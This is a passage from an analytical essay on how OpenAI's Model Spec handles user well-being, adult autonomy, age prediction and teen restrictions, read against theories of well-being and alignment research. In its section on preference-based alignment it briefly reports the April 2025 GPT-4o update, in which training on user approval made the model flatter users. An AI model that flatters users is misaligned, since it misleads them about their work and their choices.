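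The other reading is that OpenAI treats human connection as good for people whether or not they want it. The best evidence is its use of the word "desire". A user who loses the desire for friends no longer has a preference that solitude frustrates, so on the simplest preference-satisfaction view nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI still counts it as a violation if the relationship with the model undermined that desire. The approved answer about romantic feelings also refers to "what really matters in life", which seems to assume a view of what that is.

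A defender of informed preferences can reply by appealing to the idea of adapted preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes are sour. Many philosophers give such preferences less weight. A company has even less right to cite a preference its own product created. If months of conversation with ChatGPT dulled someone's interest in other people, OpenAI could not cite their contentment as proof that it had served them well, especially if the prospect would have horrified them at the start.

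Suppose that in five years the translator has let both friendships lapse. She understands how it happened, has read the studies, and says she would do it again. A defender of informed preferences would have little to object to unless the chatbot had manipulated her. An objective-list theorist would say that she has lost something valuable without noticing. Under the October 2025 wording, the model should not have taken part in a relationship that had this effect, even though she approves of it afterward.

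Even so, OpenAI does not try to promote friendship. If a man who has never wanted much company talks to ChatGPT every night, the model need not send him to a club or ask about his social life, because the conversations take away nothing he had. OpenAI restricts how its own product may affect people's relationships and otherwise leaves them to live as they like. But it still has to treat it as a loss when someone stops wanting other people's company, and the translator, who is happy with her evenings, may reasonably ask why OpenAI should decide that.

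## Deciding who is an adult: age prediction and rules for teenagers

If the translator were 16, OpenAI would not want ChatGPT to tell her it had missed her, even in a role-play. The principle of treating adults like adults therefore depends on knowing which users are adults. ChatGPT has no direct way to check, since a 15-year-old can enter a false date of birth. When Altman set out the principle in September 2025, he wrote that OpenAI would first have to separate users under 18 from adults, and that it was building a system to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT.

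### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI calls this system age prediction. In December 2025 it was in the early stages of rolling the system out on ChatGPT's consumer plans, and in January 2026 it published more detail. Users who say they are between 13 and 17 go straight into the version for teenagers, so the system matters most for people who claim to be adults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system combines a user's stated age with the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late November 2026, also lists the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI does not explain there how much weight each signal gets.

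OpenAI applies the teen version if the system is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. Taken literally, that rule would give the teen version to nearly everyone who opens an account, because a new account has no history. OpenAI presumably uses the stated date of birth to decide most of those cases.

The system also revises its estimates, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for years may get an email about a move to the teen version. They can keep using the teen version or prove their age through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once Persona confirms that a user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that user's age.

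In the teen version, ChatGPT limits gore, risky viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. It also shows no advertisements. OpenAI may show them to adults on its Free and Go plans, so it can lose revenue when it moves a free user to the teen version. That gives the company a reason to classify users as adults when it is unsure of their age, although its stated policy is to give such users the teen version.

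It is less clear where the system operates. In January OpenAI expected to launch it in the European Union within weeks, but *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, an OpenAI paper that was online in May 2026, still said the launch there would come "soon". The November help page explains how users in Italy can stop OpenAI from predicting their age, which suggests that the system now runs in at least one EU country. The page does not list any others, and it says that not every account can use Persona.

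### Errors in both directions

The only public error rate is for minors, 12 percent of whom the system took for adults. Tangermann attributes this figure to inside sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for a March 2026 report, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. The share of adults whom the system takes for minors does not appear to be public.

A hypothetical example shows why the second rate matters. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and the system mistakes 5 percent of adults for minors. Suppose OpenAI could also choose a stricter setting that moves accounts to the teen version on weaker evidence, which would halve the number of minors it misses and double the number of adults it misjudges.

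| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12%, or 1.2 million | 6%, or 0.6 million |
| Adults treated as minors | 5%, or 4.5 million | 10%, or 9 million |
| Adults as a share of everyone in the teen version | 34% | 49% |

Even under the original setting, a third of the people in the teen version would be adults, because ChatGPT has so many more adult users. Under the stricter setting, OpenAI would misclassify seven or eight more adults as minors for each additional minor it correctly identified. Whether that is justified depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the person misclassified.

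Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can correct the error, and those who want the full version have a reason to do so. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult has no such reason and may never learn of the error. This supports OpenAI's policy of choosing the teen version when in doubt, as long as adults can get out of it easily.

### The Under-18 Principles

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec to supplement the rules for all users. In these principles, OpenAI commits to putting teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships, being transparent, and treating "teens like teens", which means not talking down to them or treating them as adults.

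The principles are strictest on role-play. Fox News reports that the model must avoid immersive romantic role-play, first-person intimacy, and violent or sexual role-play with teenagers, even if it isn't graphic. It must also refuse to take part in dangerous activities or substance misuse. According to OpenAI's release notes, the refusal also covers "any efforts to conceal harm", so the model should not help a 15-year-old hide a drug problem from her parents. When it detects a credible risk, it should suggest something safer and encourage the teenager to involve a parent, guardian, professional or other trusted adult.

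A teenager cannot remove these rules by asking. In the December 2025 version of the Spec (the Chinese developer site CSDN reproduces its opening part), system messages can tell the model to follow the Under-18 Principles in a particular conversation, and they outrank anything a user types. An adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a teenager therefore probably gains nothing by telling the model "I'm 42" and has to verify their age through Persona.

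Suppose a user asks for help with a short story about a boy whose brother kills himself. If the user is an adult, OpenAI wants the model to help write it. Altman wrote that for teenagers, OpenAI would train the model not to discuss suicide or self-harm "even in a creative writing setting", so the model would have to decline. Under the December principles, if the model detects a credible risk, it should also encourage the teenager to talk to someone they trust.

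A ban that broad would make it hard to help a 16-year-old with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. OpenAI's later wording is less restrictive and does not clearly rule out the essay, or even the story. In December it told the model to refuse to "participate in" self-harm, and in January it wrote about reducing teenagers' exposure to depictions of self-harm.

OpenAI also treats privacy differently for teenagers at risk of suicide. It had chosen not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but in September 2025 Altman wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who was having suicidal thoughts. If it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

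### What changed in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI named the teen version ChatGPT for Teens and revised the Under-18 Principles. The earlier text had dealt mainly with role-play. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model now should not use romantic language with teenagers at all, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the model should also avoid terms of endearment, and that teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break.

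These rules are much stricter than the one on real-world ties, which lets an adult have a warm companion as long as it does not displace other people. Under these rules, a 17-year-old cannot have one even if he has many close friends. The August wording predates the Spec's reorganization that October, so it may have changed, but the November help page still lists romantic role-play among the things ChatGPT limits for teenagers.

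If a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, ChatGPT can also redirect them to Study Mode, which guides them through the problem with questions. In the Spec's older example of a math tutor, a developer decided that the student should get hints instead of solutions. For teenagers, OpenAI makes that decision itself, while for an adult it would wait until the user had mentioned wanting to learn. It still lets both teenagers and parents choose the hours when Study Mode is on by default.

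### Why OpenAI puts safety first

Altman said that for teenagers, OpenAI puts safety "ahead of privacy and freedom" because the technology is new and powerful and minors need significant protection. He conceded that the company's principles conflict and that not everyone would agree with how it had resolved that conflict.

In January 2026 OpenAI gave more specific reasons, citing research on how teenagers differ from adults in perceiving risk, controlling impulses, responding to peers and regulating emotion. All four affect how well a person chooses, so this is mostly an argument for soft paternalism. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of the principles, supports a more protective approach for younger users. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, also wrote in a statement OpenAI published that young people might benefit from AI if they balance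 it with human contact.

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that without a safe version teenagers would go to "a less safe model experience". Her argument is an answer to critics who want to keep teenagers away from chatbots altogether. By the same reasoning, OpenAI can't sensibly be too strict, because a teenager who finds ChatGPT too restrictive can switch to a rival product.

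Teenagers who give up freedom for safety should be safer as a result. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch, and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that the model refused explicit sexual role-play. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, the parents received no alerts.

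On this evidence, OpenAI restricts teenagers' role-play more reliably than it warns their families. Common Sense Media campaigns against AI companions for children, and OpenAI promises alerts only in limited high-risk situations, but most parents would expect an alert if their child talked explicitly about suicide.

### Age as a stand-in for competence

People don't suddenly become better judges of risk when they turn 18, and some 16-year-olds choose more carefully than their parents. The Under-18 Principles apply to both 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

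In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They found that people reasoned about as well as adults by around 16, but self-restraint and resistance to pressure kept developing past 18. If so, OpenAI has good grounds to restrict a teenager's romantic role-play at midnight, when impulses and emotions matter most, but weaker grounds to stop a 17-year-old from writing a sad story over several calm afternoons.

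Some institutions judge young people individually. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, Britain's highest court held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they understand well enough what it involves. A doctor can assess that by talking to the patient, but a chatbot would have to test its users' maturity, and OpenAI would learn far more about them from the test than their age. Mill also accepted a fixed age of adulthood, set by law.

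OpenAI does not defend the age of 18 as an exact measure of competence. Its commitment to treat teens like teens partly addresses this imprecision by promising not to be condescending, but it does not distinguish older teenagers from younger ones. OpenAI leaves the separate problem of adults who are temporarily not competent to its rules on self-harm, delusions and mania, which apply to all users.

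### The cost to adults

If a math teacher often asks ChatGPT about algebra homework, the system could mistake her for a pupil, and ChatGPT may start steering her toward Study Mode when she only wants an answer key. Feinberg's soft paternalist may briefly stop a stranger to find out whether they know a bridge is unsafe, and a quick age check can be defended in the same way. But having to submit a photograph to prove her age is more intrusive than being stopped at the bridge.

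Altman considered the loss of privacy worthwhile. OpenAI also says that the check is fast, that the company never receives the selfie or ID, and that adults can keep using the teen version without taking the check. Most adults currently lose little by using the teen version, because OpenAI has shelved the erotica it promised to verified adults. Adults who write violent fiction or enjoy romantic role-play lose more.

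The reply is weaker on consent. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* criticizes OpenAI for describing the check as identity verification without plainly calling it biometric or facial recognition. An adult who objects to OpenAI analyzing what they discuss and when they use ChatGPT can stop it only by verifying their age, if their account allows that. Either way, they have to reveal something about themselves to be treated as an adult.

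### What older teenagers can claim

OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a table comparing the versions for adults and teenagers, lists "user autonomy" only in the adult column. The teenage column adds safeguards and encouragement to seek support offline. But anyone who values autonomy partly because people learn to make choices by practicing should want 17-year-olds to have a good deal of it.

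OpenAI leaves teenagers some control. Parents can link an account only with the teenager's permission, according to OpenAI's October 2025 document *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, which also recognizes teenagers' privacy rights. Linked parents cannot read the teenager's conversations. In the United States, eligible teenagers can connect their medical records to ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not let them ask it for flirtatious messages. A linked parent can turn off the medical records feature.

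Involving adults is riskier when they are the source of the danger. A gay 17-year-old whose parents would throw him out, for example, has good reason not to tell them. OpenAI's rule concerns hiding harm, and being gay is not a harm, so the model can help him think about whom to tell. It can also point him to a teacher or doctor, since the principles do not require the adult to be a parent. He can disconnect a linked account at any time, but eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that ChatGPT then notifies the parent, who may ask why.

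## Which theory of well-being fits the cases

OpenAI has not published a theory of what is good for its users, but its rules may still rest on one. The table shows which theory would recommend what OpenAI tells its models to do in each of the seven cases, and gives the date of each rule. The last column requires no theory of well-being, only the principle that nobody should interfere with a competent adult's own affairs, whatever would be best for that adult.

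| Stated wish | OpenAI's rule | Actual preferences | Informed preferences | Objective list | Autonomy as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business plan for a tobacco company | Write it without moral comment (October 2025) | Write it | Write it, adding facts the founder may have missed | Write it, perhaps asking if the work is worthwhile | Write it |
| An angry email to a manager | Mention a likely regret, then send it (October 2026) | Send it, unless the user wants something else more | Hold it back if regret is almost certain | Discourage it if it would ruin a good relationship | Warn the user, then send it |
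| An opinion on a first novel, from a user who enjoys praise | Criticize honestly unless the user asks for praise (October 2025) | Praise it if the user wants praise most | Criticize honestly | Criticize honestly, perhaps even if the user asks for praise | Don't mislead, but praise it on request |
| Erotica for an adult | Allow some (February 2025), though ChatGPT does not offer it | Write it | Write it after explaining the risks | Write it unless it displaces a better relationship | Leave the choice to the adult, though OpenAI need not supply it |
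| Instructions for suicide | Refuse and guide the user toward help (October 2025) | Comply if the wish to die is strongest | Refuse in a crisis that would pass | Refuse if the person's life could still contain much good | Refuse while competence is in doubt |
| More affection from a chatbot | Allow it unless it undermines the capacity or desire for human contact (October 2025) | Give it | Give it if the user would still want it knowing the risks | Limit it if friendships suffer | Give it and be honest about the risks |
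| Romantic role-play for a 16-year-old | Refuse (August 2026) | Give it | Refuse if the later adult would object | Refuse if it gets in the way of growing up | Refuse, because minors have a weaker claim to decide |

All four views lead to the tobacco plan, so OpenAI's rule there supports none of them over the others. The teenager's case is nearly as uninformative, since few people think a 16-year-old's wish is enough to decide the question.

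The actual-preference view fits the cases worst, because it can't explain why the model refuses someone who, that night, wants to die more than anything else. It can explain the warning about the email, since the user wants a promotion as well as revenge and may want the promotion more. An objective-list theorist would often be stricter than OpenAI. Most such lists include knowledge, so the best man might get criticism of his wedding speech even after asking for praise.

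Informed preferences and respect for autonomy both fit the cases well and usually support the same response. They support different responses to the angry email when the user is almost certain to regret it, so that case is the best test between them.

### Deference does not entail a theory of well-being

A bank cashier who knows that a customer plans to lend his savings to an unreliable cousin can hand over the money without believing that the loan will be good for the customer. The cashier may think that the money belongs to the customer, that the bank knows too little about the cousin, or that a bank that questioned withdrawals would soon lose its customers. OpenAI can have the same kinds of reasons for doing what users ask.

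The point is easy to miss because the preference-satisfaction view is so common. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can fare well or badly, quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron, who called this view the dominant account among economists and philosophers for about a century. Someone who takes it for granted may treat "give people what they ask for" and "make people better off" as the same instruction.

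Mill kept his theory of well-being separate from his case against paternalism. In *Utilitarianism* he held that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing good in itself. Yet in *On Liberty* he argued for leaving adults to run their own lives, partly because he doubted that others would judge well for them. He thought the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly.

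That reason applies to a chatbot that has seen three messages, but it weakens as the model learns more about the user. Someone who has discussed their job, health and marriage with ChatGPT for two years may have told it more than they have told most of their friends. If OpenAI deferred to users only out of doubt, it should expect to defer less as its models improve. Yet when it rewrote the Spec for more capable models in October 2026, it still told them not to substitute their own judgment for the user's, partly because it wants to keep AI under human control.

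Respect for autonomy does not weaken as models improve, and OpenAI appeals to it by name. In the October 2025 version of its red-line principles, which cover every use of its models, OpenAI promises not to allow uses that involve manipulation or "undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged a year later. The principles also cover safety, human rights and privacy, but they do not describe what a good life is.

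Autonomy may itself be good for people, in which case it belongs in a theory of well-being after all. Mill called individuality one of the elements of well-being. What a model should do depends partly on whether autonomy is a good to promote or a limit on interference. Someone who wanted users to end up with as much autonomy as possible might refuse to write their difficult emails for a year so that they learned to write their own, while someone who saw autonomy as a limit would write the emails. OpenAI mostly treats autonomy as a limit, since it wants the model to write them unless the user has mentioned wanting to learn, and even then to offer a choice.

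A company can also defer to its users out of commercial and legal caution, without any moral reason. Users dislike being lectured and can switch to a rival chatbot. A company that claimed to know what was good for them might be held responsible when it was wrong. OpenAI lists keeping its license to operate among its goals, so it acknowledges some of this motive.

### What Railton and Parfit add

Among theories of well-being, the informed-preference view comes closest to OpenAI's rules. Peter Railton gave an influential version in "Moral Realism" (1986). In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with full knowledge of his body, character and circumstances and no mistakes in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie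 to drink clear fluids. On this account, Lonnie's good is whatever Lonnie-Plus would want him to want.

Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, who has perfect information, would want for someone in Lonnie's position, ignorance included. This can differ from what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, since he has no use for a guidebook. In the case of the angry email, the test is what a calm, fully informed employee would want the tired and furious one to do. That might be to go to bed rather than to write what the calm employee would write.

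Besides the email, OpenAI's October 2026 passage on reflection, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives the example of a user who may come to see that a choice that feels harder now better serves their "deeper commitments". Parfit's discussion in *Reasons and Persons* helps explain why a commitment should count for more than an urge.

Parfit imagines offering to make you addicted to a drug. You would wake each morning with a very strong desire for another injection, and he would supply as many as you need for the rest of your life. The injections would bring no pleasure, but you would always get them in time to avoid suffering. If well-being were the sum of fulfilled desires, the addiction would greatly improve your life, yet most people would turn it down. Parfit suggests that the theory should instead count global preferences, which are preferences about how part or all of one's life should go.

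A company that measured its success by adding up thumbs-up clicks or nightly visits would make the mistake Parfit describes. If each evening the translator spends with ChatGPT creates a craving that the next one satisfies, the total rises whether or not she prefers to live that way. To apply Parfit's test, the company would have to ask her which life she prefers.

### Whether a model should act on its prediction

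According to the informed-preference theory, a user's good is what a better-informed version of them would want for them. If so, a model that could predict those wants would seem to have strong reason to act on them. OpenAI tells the model not to, and a defender of the theory has to explain why.

One explanation distinguishes the goal of a decision from the best way to make it. Investors want the highest return, but most do better by buying an index fund than by guessing which shares will rise. Railton's "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) defends this kind of distinction for morality. OpenAI might likewise hold that informed preferences determine what is good for users, and that a model serves those preferences best by not guessing at them.

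This works only while the guesses are poor. Suppose a model holds 100 emails until morning because it expects their senders to regret them. If it is right about 60, it has delayed 40 people who meant what they wrote, and many of them will stop trusting it with their email. If it is right about 99, it has delayed only one such person and kept the rest from sending something they would regret. At some level of accuracy, a company that cared only about informed preferences would let the model hold the emails, but OpenAI sets no such level in the passage.

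A defender can reply that almost everyone's informed self would want to make their own choices, including mistakes. In that case, even a perfect prediction would favor sending the email. But this reply makes the theory hard to distinguish from respect for autonomy, and its claim isn't true of everyone. The user who told the model in March not to send a terrible message to their brother, no matter what they said later, wanted to be overruled.

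OpenAI objects to a model privately deciding what someone wants because this undermines human agency. That objection holds no matter how accurate the model is, so the autonomy reading fits this case better.

### Objections to the informed-preference view

Philosophers have also doubted that an idealized self has any authority over the real one. In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), Connie Rosati argues that no single person could take in everything relevant. For instance, someone may need a nun's outlook to know what it is like to live as a nun, and with that outlook they could not also appreciate a gambler's life from the inside. A being who managed both would have a character very different from the user's, and the user could fairly ask why that being's wishes should count as their own.

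David Sobel raised a related worry in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). A vastly better-informed version of me might regard my ordinary life much as I would regard living with severe brain damage, and might prefer that I were dead, but it would not follow that my life is bad for me.

OpenAI's procedure for the email avoids most of this because the model tells the user about the promotion and the user decides. Nobody has to rely on what an imaginary, fully informed person would choose. If a model said "you would agree with me if you knew more" and then acted on it, the user could not check that claim.

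More information also does little for people who have learned to want too little. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet apparently felt no anger about it until a government program encouraged them to see their situation differently. Similarly, a chatbot user might ask how to be less irritating so that her husband will stop checking her phone. She knows every relevant fact about the marriage, so a theory that corrects desires only for ignorance may endorse her wish. An objective-list theorist can say that freedom from a spouse's surveillance is good for her even if she has stopped hoping for it. Under the October 2026 passage, the model could raise the husband's behavior for her to consider, but it would not decide for her.

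Some preferences have nothing to do with the life of the person who holds them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Long afterward, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. It seems absurd that this makes Parfit's own life go better. He therefore considers a narrower theory that counts only preferences about one's own life, though it is hard to say exactly which preferences those are.

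The objection is a problem for explaining OpenAI's deference by users' well-being, because many requests to ChatGPT are not about the user's own good. Someone may ask for help with an application to donate a kidney to a stranger, or with a letter to save a library in a town they will never revisit. OpenAI wants the model to help with these as readily as with a training plan. The kidney donor may even end up slightly worse off, and knows and accepts this. Respect for people's decisions explains this help more easily than concern for their well-being does.

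### The dispute over aligning AI with preferences

AI researchers make a version of this argument about training, where the preferences are often clicks and rankings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes what it calls the preferentist approach. Its adherents describe people as maximizing the fulfillment of their preferences and treat this as the standard of rational action. They align an AI system with one person by having it fulfill that person's preferences, or with many people by adding their preferences together.

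The usual model of human choice in this work allows for error by making the probability that a person picks option c proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]). Here E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from the option, and β measures how consistently they pick the better one. Suppose 70 of 100 users choose a flattering review of their novel over a frank one. If β is 1, the formula implies the flattering review is worth ln(70/30), or about 0.85, more to a typical user.

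But many of the 70 may have mistaken praise for an impartial opinion, as participants did in the experiments on sycophancy. The formula allows for random mistakes but not for many people making the same one. Another million ratings would therefore make the figure of 0.85 more precise but no more accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that choices alone can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to thwart their own preferences, even if a researcher favors simpler explanations. So inferring what a user really wants requires assuming which of the user's choices were mistakes.

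Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think informed preferences help when a person changes their mind because they have learned something. They don't think this works when a person's values change through drift, deliberate effort or a new way of life, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. They also consider counting a person's past, present and future selves together, but somebody would have to decide how much weight each one gets. The same decision arises for the user who gave opposite instructions in March and June.

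The proposed alternative is to train a general-purpose assistant to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant is unsure of what the person wants and doesn't carry preferences from one setting into another without good reason. Because the options in a hard choice may not be comparable, it informs the person and stays agnostic about which is best. It puts a person's values ahead of a passing request when they conflict. It may also try to dissuade someone who is acting in anger, and may refuse to harm others directly.

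OpenAI's rules closely resemble this ideal, even in the case of the angry user. The ideal also justifies the August 2025 guidance on breakups better than worries about reliance do. If neither staying nor leaving is better overall, any verdict ChatGPT gave would be made up.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that much existing training already works this way, whatever its practitioners call it. Companies usually ask paid raters to judge an answer's quality, such as whether it is accurate or follows the instructions, rather than to say what they want. By that standard, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a step toward true preference matching, because OpenAI trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers, and the result supports the researchers' criticism of that approach.

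OpenAI falls short of their proposal in one respect. They want everyone affected to negotiate an assistant's standards. OpenAI collects comments and has surveyed the public, but as Newsroom America reports, the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give directions.

The proposal also has a weakness. A good doctor protects health, which doctors largely agree on how to define, but a good assistant helps people with their own goals, so the role gives little guidance when those goals are in question. For example, it doesn't determine whether a good assistant would keep the translator company every night or encourage her to call her friends.

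Later papers have taken the criticism further. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the reliance on preferences to economists' theory of revealed preference, which treats people's choices as a guide to what they want. It finds the same assumption in newer training methods that learn directly from ranked answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences during a conversation. Counting satisfied preferences therefore can't distinguish a system that respects users from one that has led them to want what it supplies.

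Other researchers would build concern for well-being into the product and let users choose it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode optimized for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next answer. A user who turned this mode on would have asked for frank advice, so giving it would not be paternalistic. The developer would still have to decide over what period to measure well-being, whose interests to include and what role the assistant should play. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends "scaffolded autonomy", in which an adviser actively supports a client who keeps the final choice. It leaves open who should specify the values that the adviser promotes.

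An opt-in mode would satisfy both defenders of autonomy and defenders of informed preferences. But the people most absorbed in a flattering chatbot may be the least likely to turn the mode on.

### Whether the exceptions need objective goods

Impaired judgment explains most of OpenAI's rule on suicide but does not fully explain its rule on mania. If the user who has not slept for two nights asked for a bread recipe instead of flights to Iceland, the model would presumably give the recipe, although the user's judgment would be no better. OpenAI's concern must therefore depend on the stakes as well as the user's state of mind.

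The medical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued similarly in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that doctors should require more evidence of competence when a patient's choice carries more risk. To apply such a standard, OpenAI needs some view of what counts as a bad outcome, but it does not need an objective list. Someone who flies to Iceland during a manic episode may run out of money or get hurt, and a hedonist, a preference theorist and an objective-list theorist would all call that bad. They would say the same of an avoidable death during a crisis that would have passed.

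The rule on real-world ties is harder to explain this way, because it protects the translator's desire for other people's company even though her judgment is sound.

OpenAI treats weakening people's ties to others differently from strengthening them, which suggests that it thinks human connection is worth having. A defender of autonomy could explain the rule against weakening ties without any claim about friendship, by saying that no product should reshape what people want without their agreement. But then OpenAI should object equally if months of conversation with ChatGPT slowly made a contented recluse long for company that he had never asked to want. OpenAI's general guidance against steering users might cover this case, but it wrote a root-level section against weakening people's ties, and that section tells the model to support their connection to the wider world.

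OpenAI could reply that a chatbot is much more likely to draw people away from their friends than to make them too sociable, and that a company guards against the more likely harm. This reply is reasonable and weakens the inference, but OpenAI is still counting it as a harm when people are drawn away from their friends.

If OpenAI holds an objective list, the list is very short. Achievement and knowledge appear on objective lists as often as friendship does, but OpenAI has no comparable root-level rule to protect them. A user who lets ChatGPT do all their writing may lose the desire to write, and one who asks it for every fact may stop being curious.

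Parfit ends his discussion of well-being with a suggestion that fits OpenAI's rule on ties better than a plain list of goods does. Perhaps neither having a good thing nor wanting it is worth much alone, and a person benefits from having something good while strongly wanting it. On that view, company does little for a lifelong recluse who doesn't want it. The translator has friends and wants them, and she could lose both the friends and the desire for them. OpenAI's rule protects her without requiring the model to make the recluse sociable.

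The word "desire" in a single section is only modest evidence that in late 2025 the company treated human connection as good for people for reasons beyond their wanting it.

### Whether OpenAI has a theory at all

OpenAI may be balancing its goals of empowering users, preventing serious harm and protecting itself, without any theory of what makes a life go well. The way it writes the Spec makes this plausible. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from research, product, legal, communications and other teams weigh in. It says they reached real consensus surprisingly often, especially when they wrote the trade-offs down precisely, but they are very unlikely to all agree about the nature of well-being as well.

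People can agree on how a model should handle a case without agreeing on a theory of well-being. Sunstein described this kind of agreement among judges in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995). Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree on a sentence, and they often avoid conflict by not raising the deeper question. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution with a body of case law, and defends the worked examples as rulings on cases that general principles cannot anticipate.

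Preventing harm to users requires some idea of what harms them, but that idea can be basic. A committee can write rules against early death, psychosis and financial ruin without discussing philosophy. Among the rules for adults in the seven cases, only the one on real-world ties clearly relies on a fuller idea of well-being.

This reading fits almost any decision. Whatever OpenAI decided about the translator, someone could describe it as a balance of the three goals. To count as an explanation, the reading has to predict something that the others do not, such as that OpenAI's exceptions will follow its legal exposure. In 2025, the company expanded its self-harm section and added the rule on ties two months after the Raines sued. That timing is consistent with the prediction, but it is equally consistent with the company having learned from the lawsuit that people were coming to harm.

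Better evidence could come from several places. If OpenAI's models became very good at predicting what users would regret and the company still told them to send the email, that would favor autonomy over informed preferences. If OpenAI let adults switch off the rule on ties after reading about the risks, it would be hard to argue that the company considers friendship good for people whether or not they want it. If OpenAI kept the rule where no court could hold it liable, legal caution would not be the main reason for the rule. The lawsuits may also reveal internal messages in which staff explain why they wrote a rule.

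The most direct evidence would be how OpenAI measures benefit in keeping its March 2026 promise about time on site. OpenAI could ask people a year later whether they were glad of the hours they spent with ChatGPT, which would suit an informed-preference view. It could also count how often they still saw their friends. If the translator said she was glad but no longer saw her friends, OpenAI would have to decide which measure to rely on.
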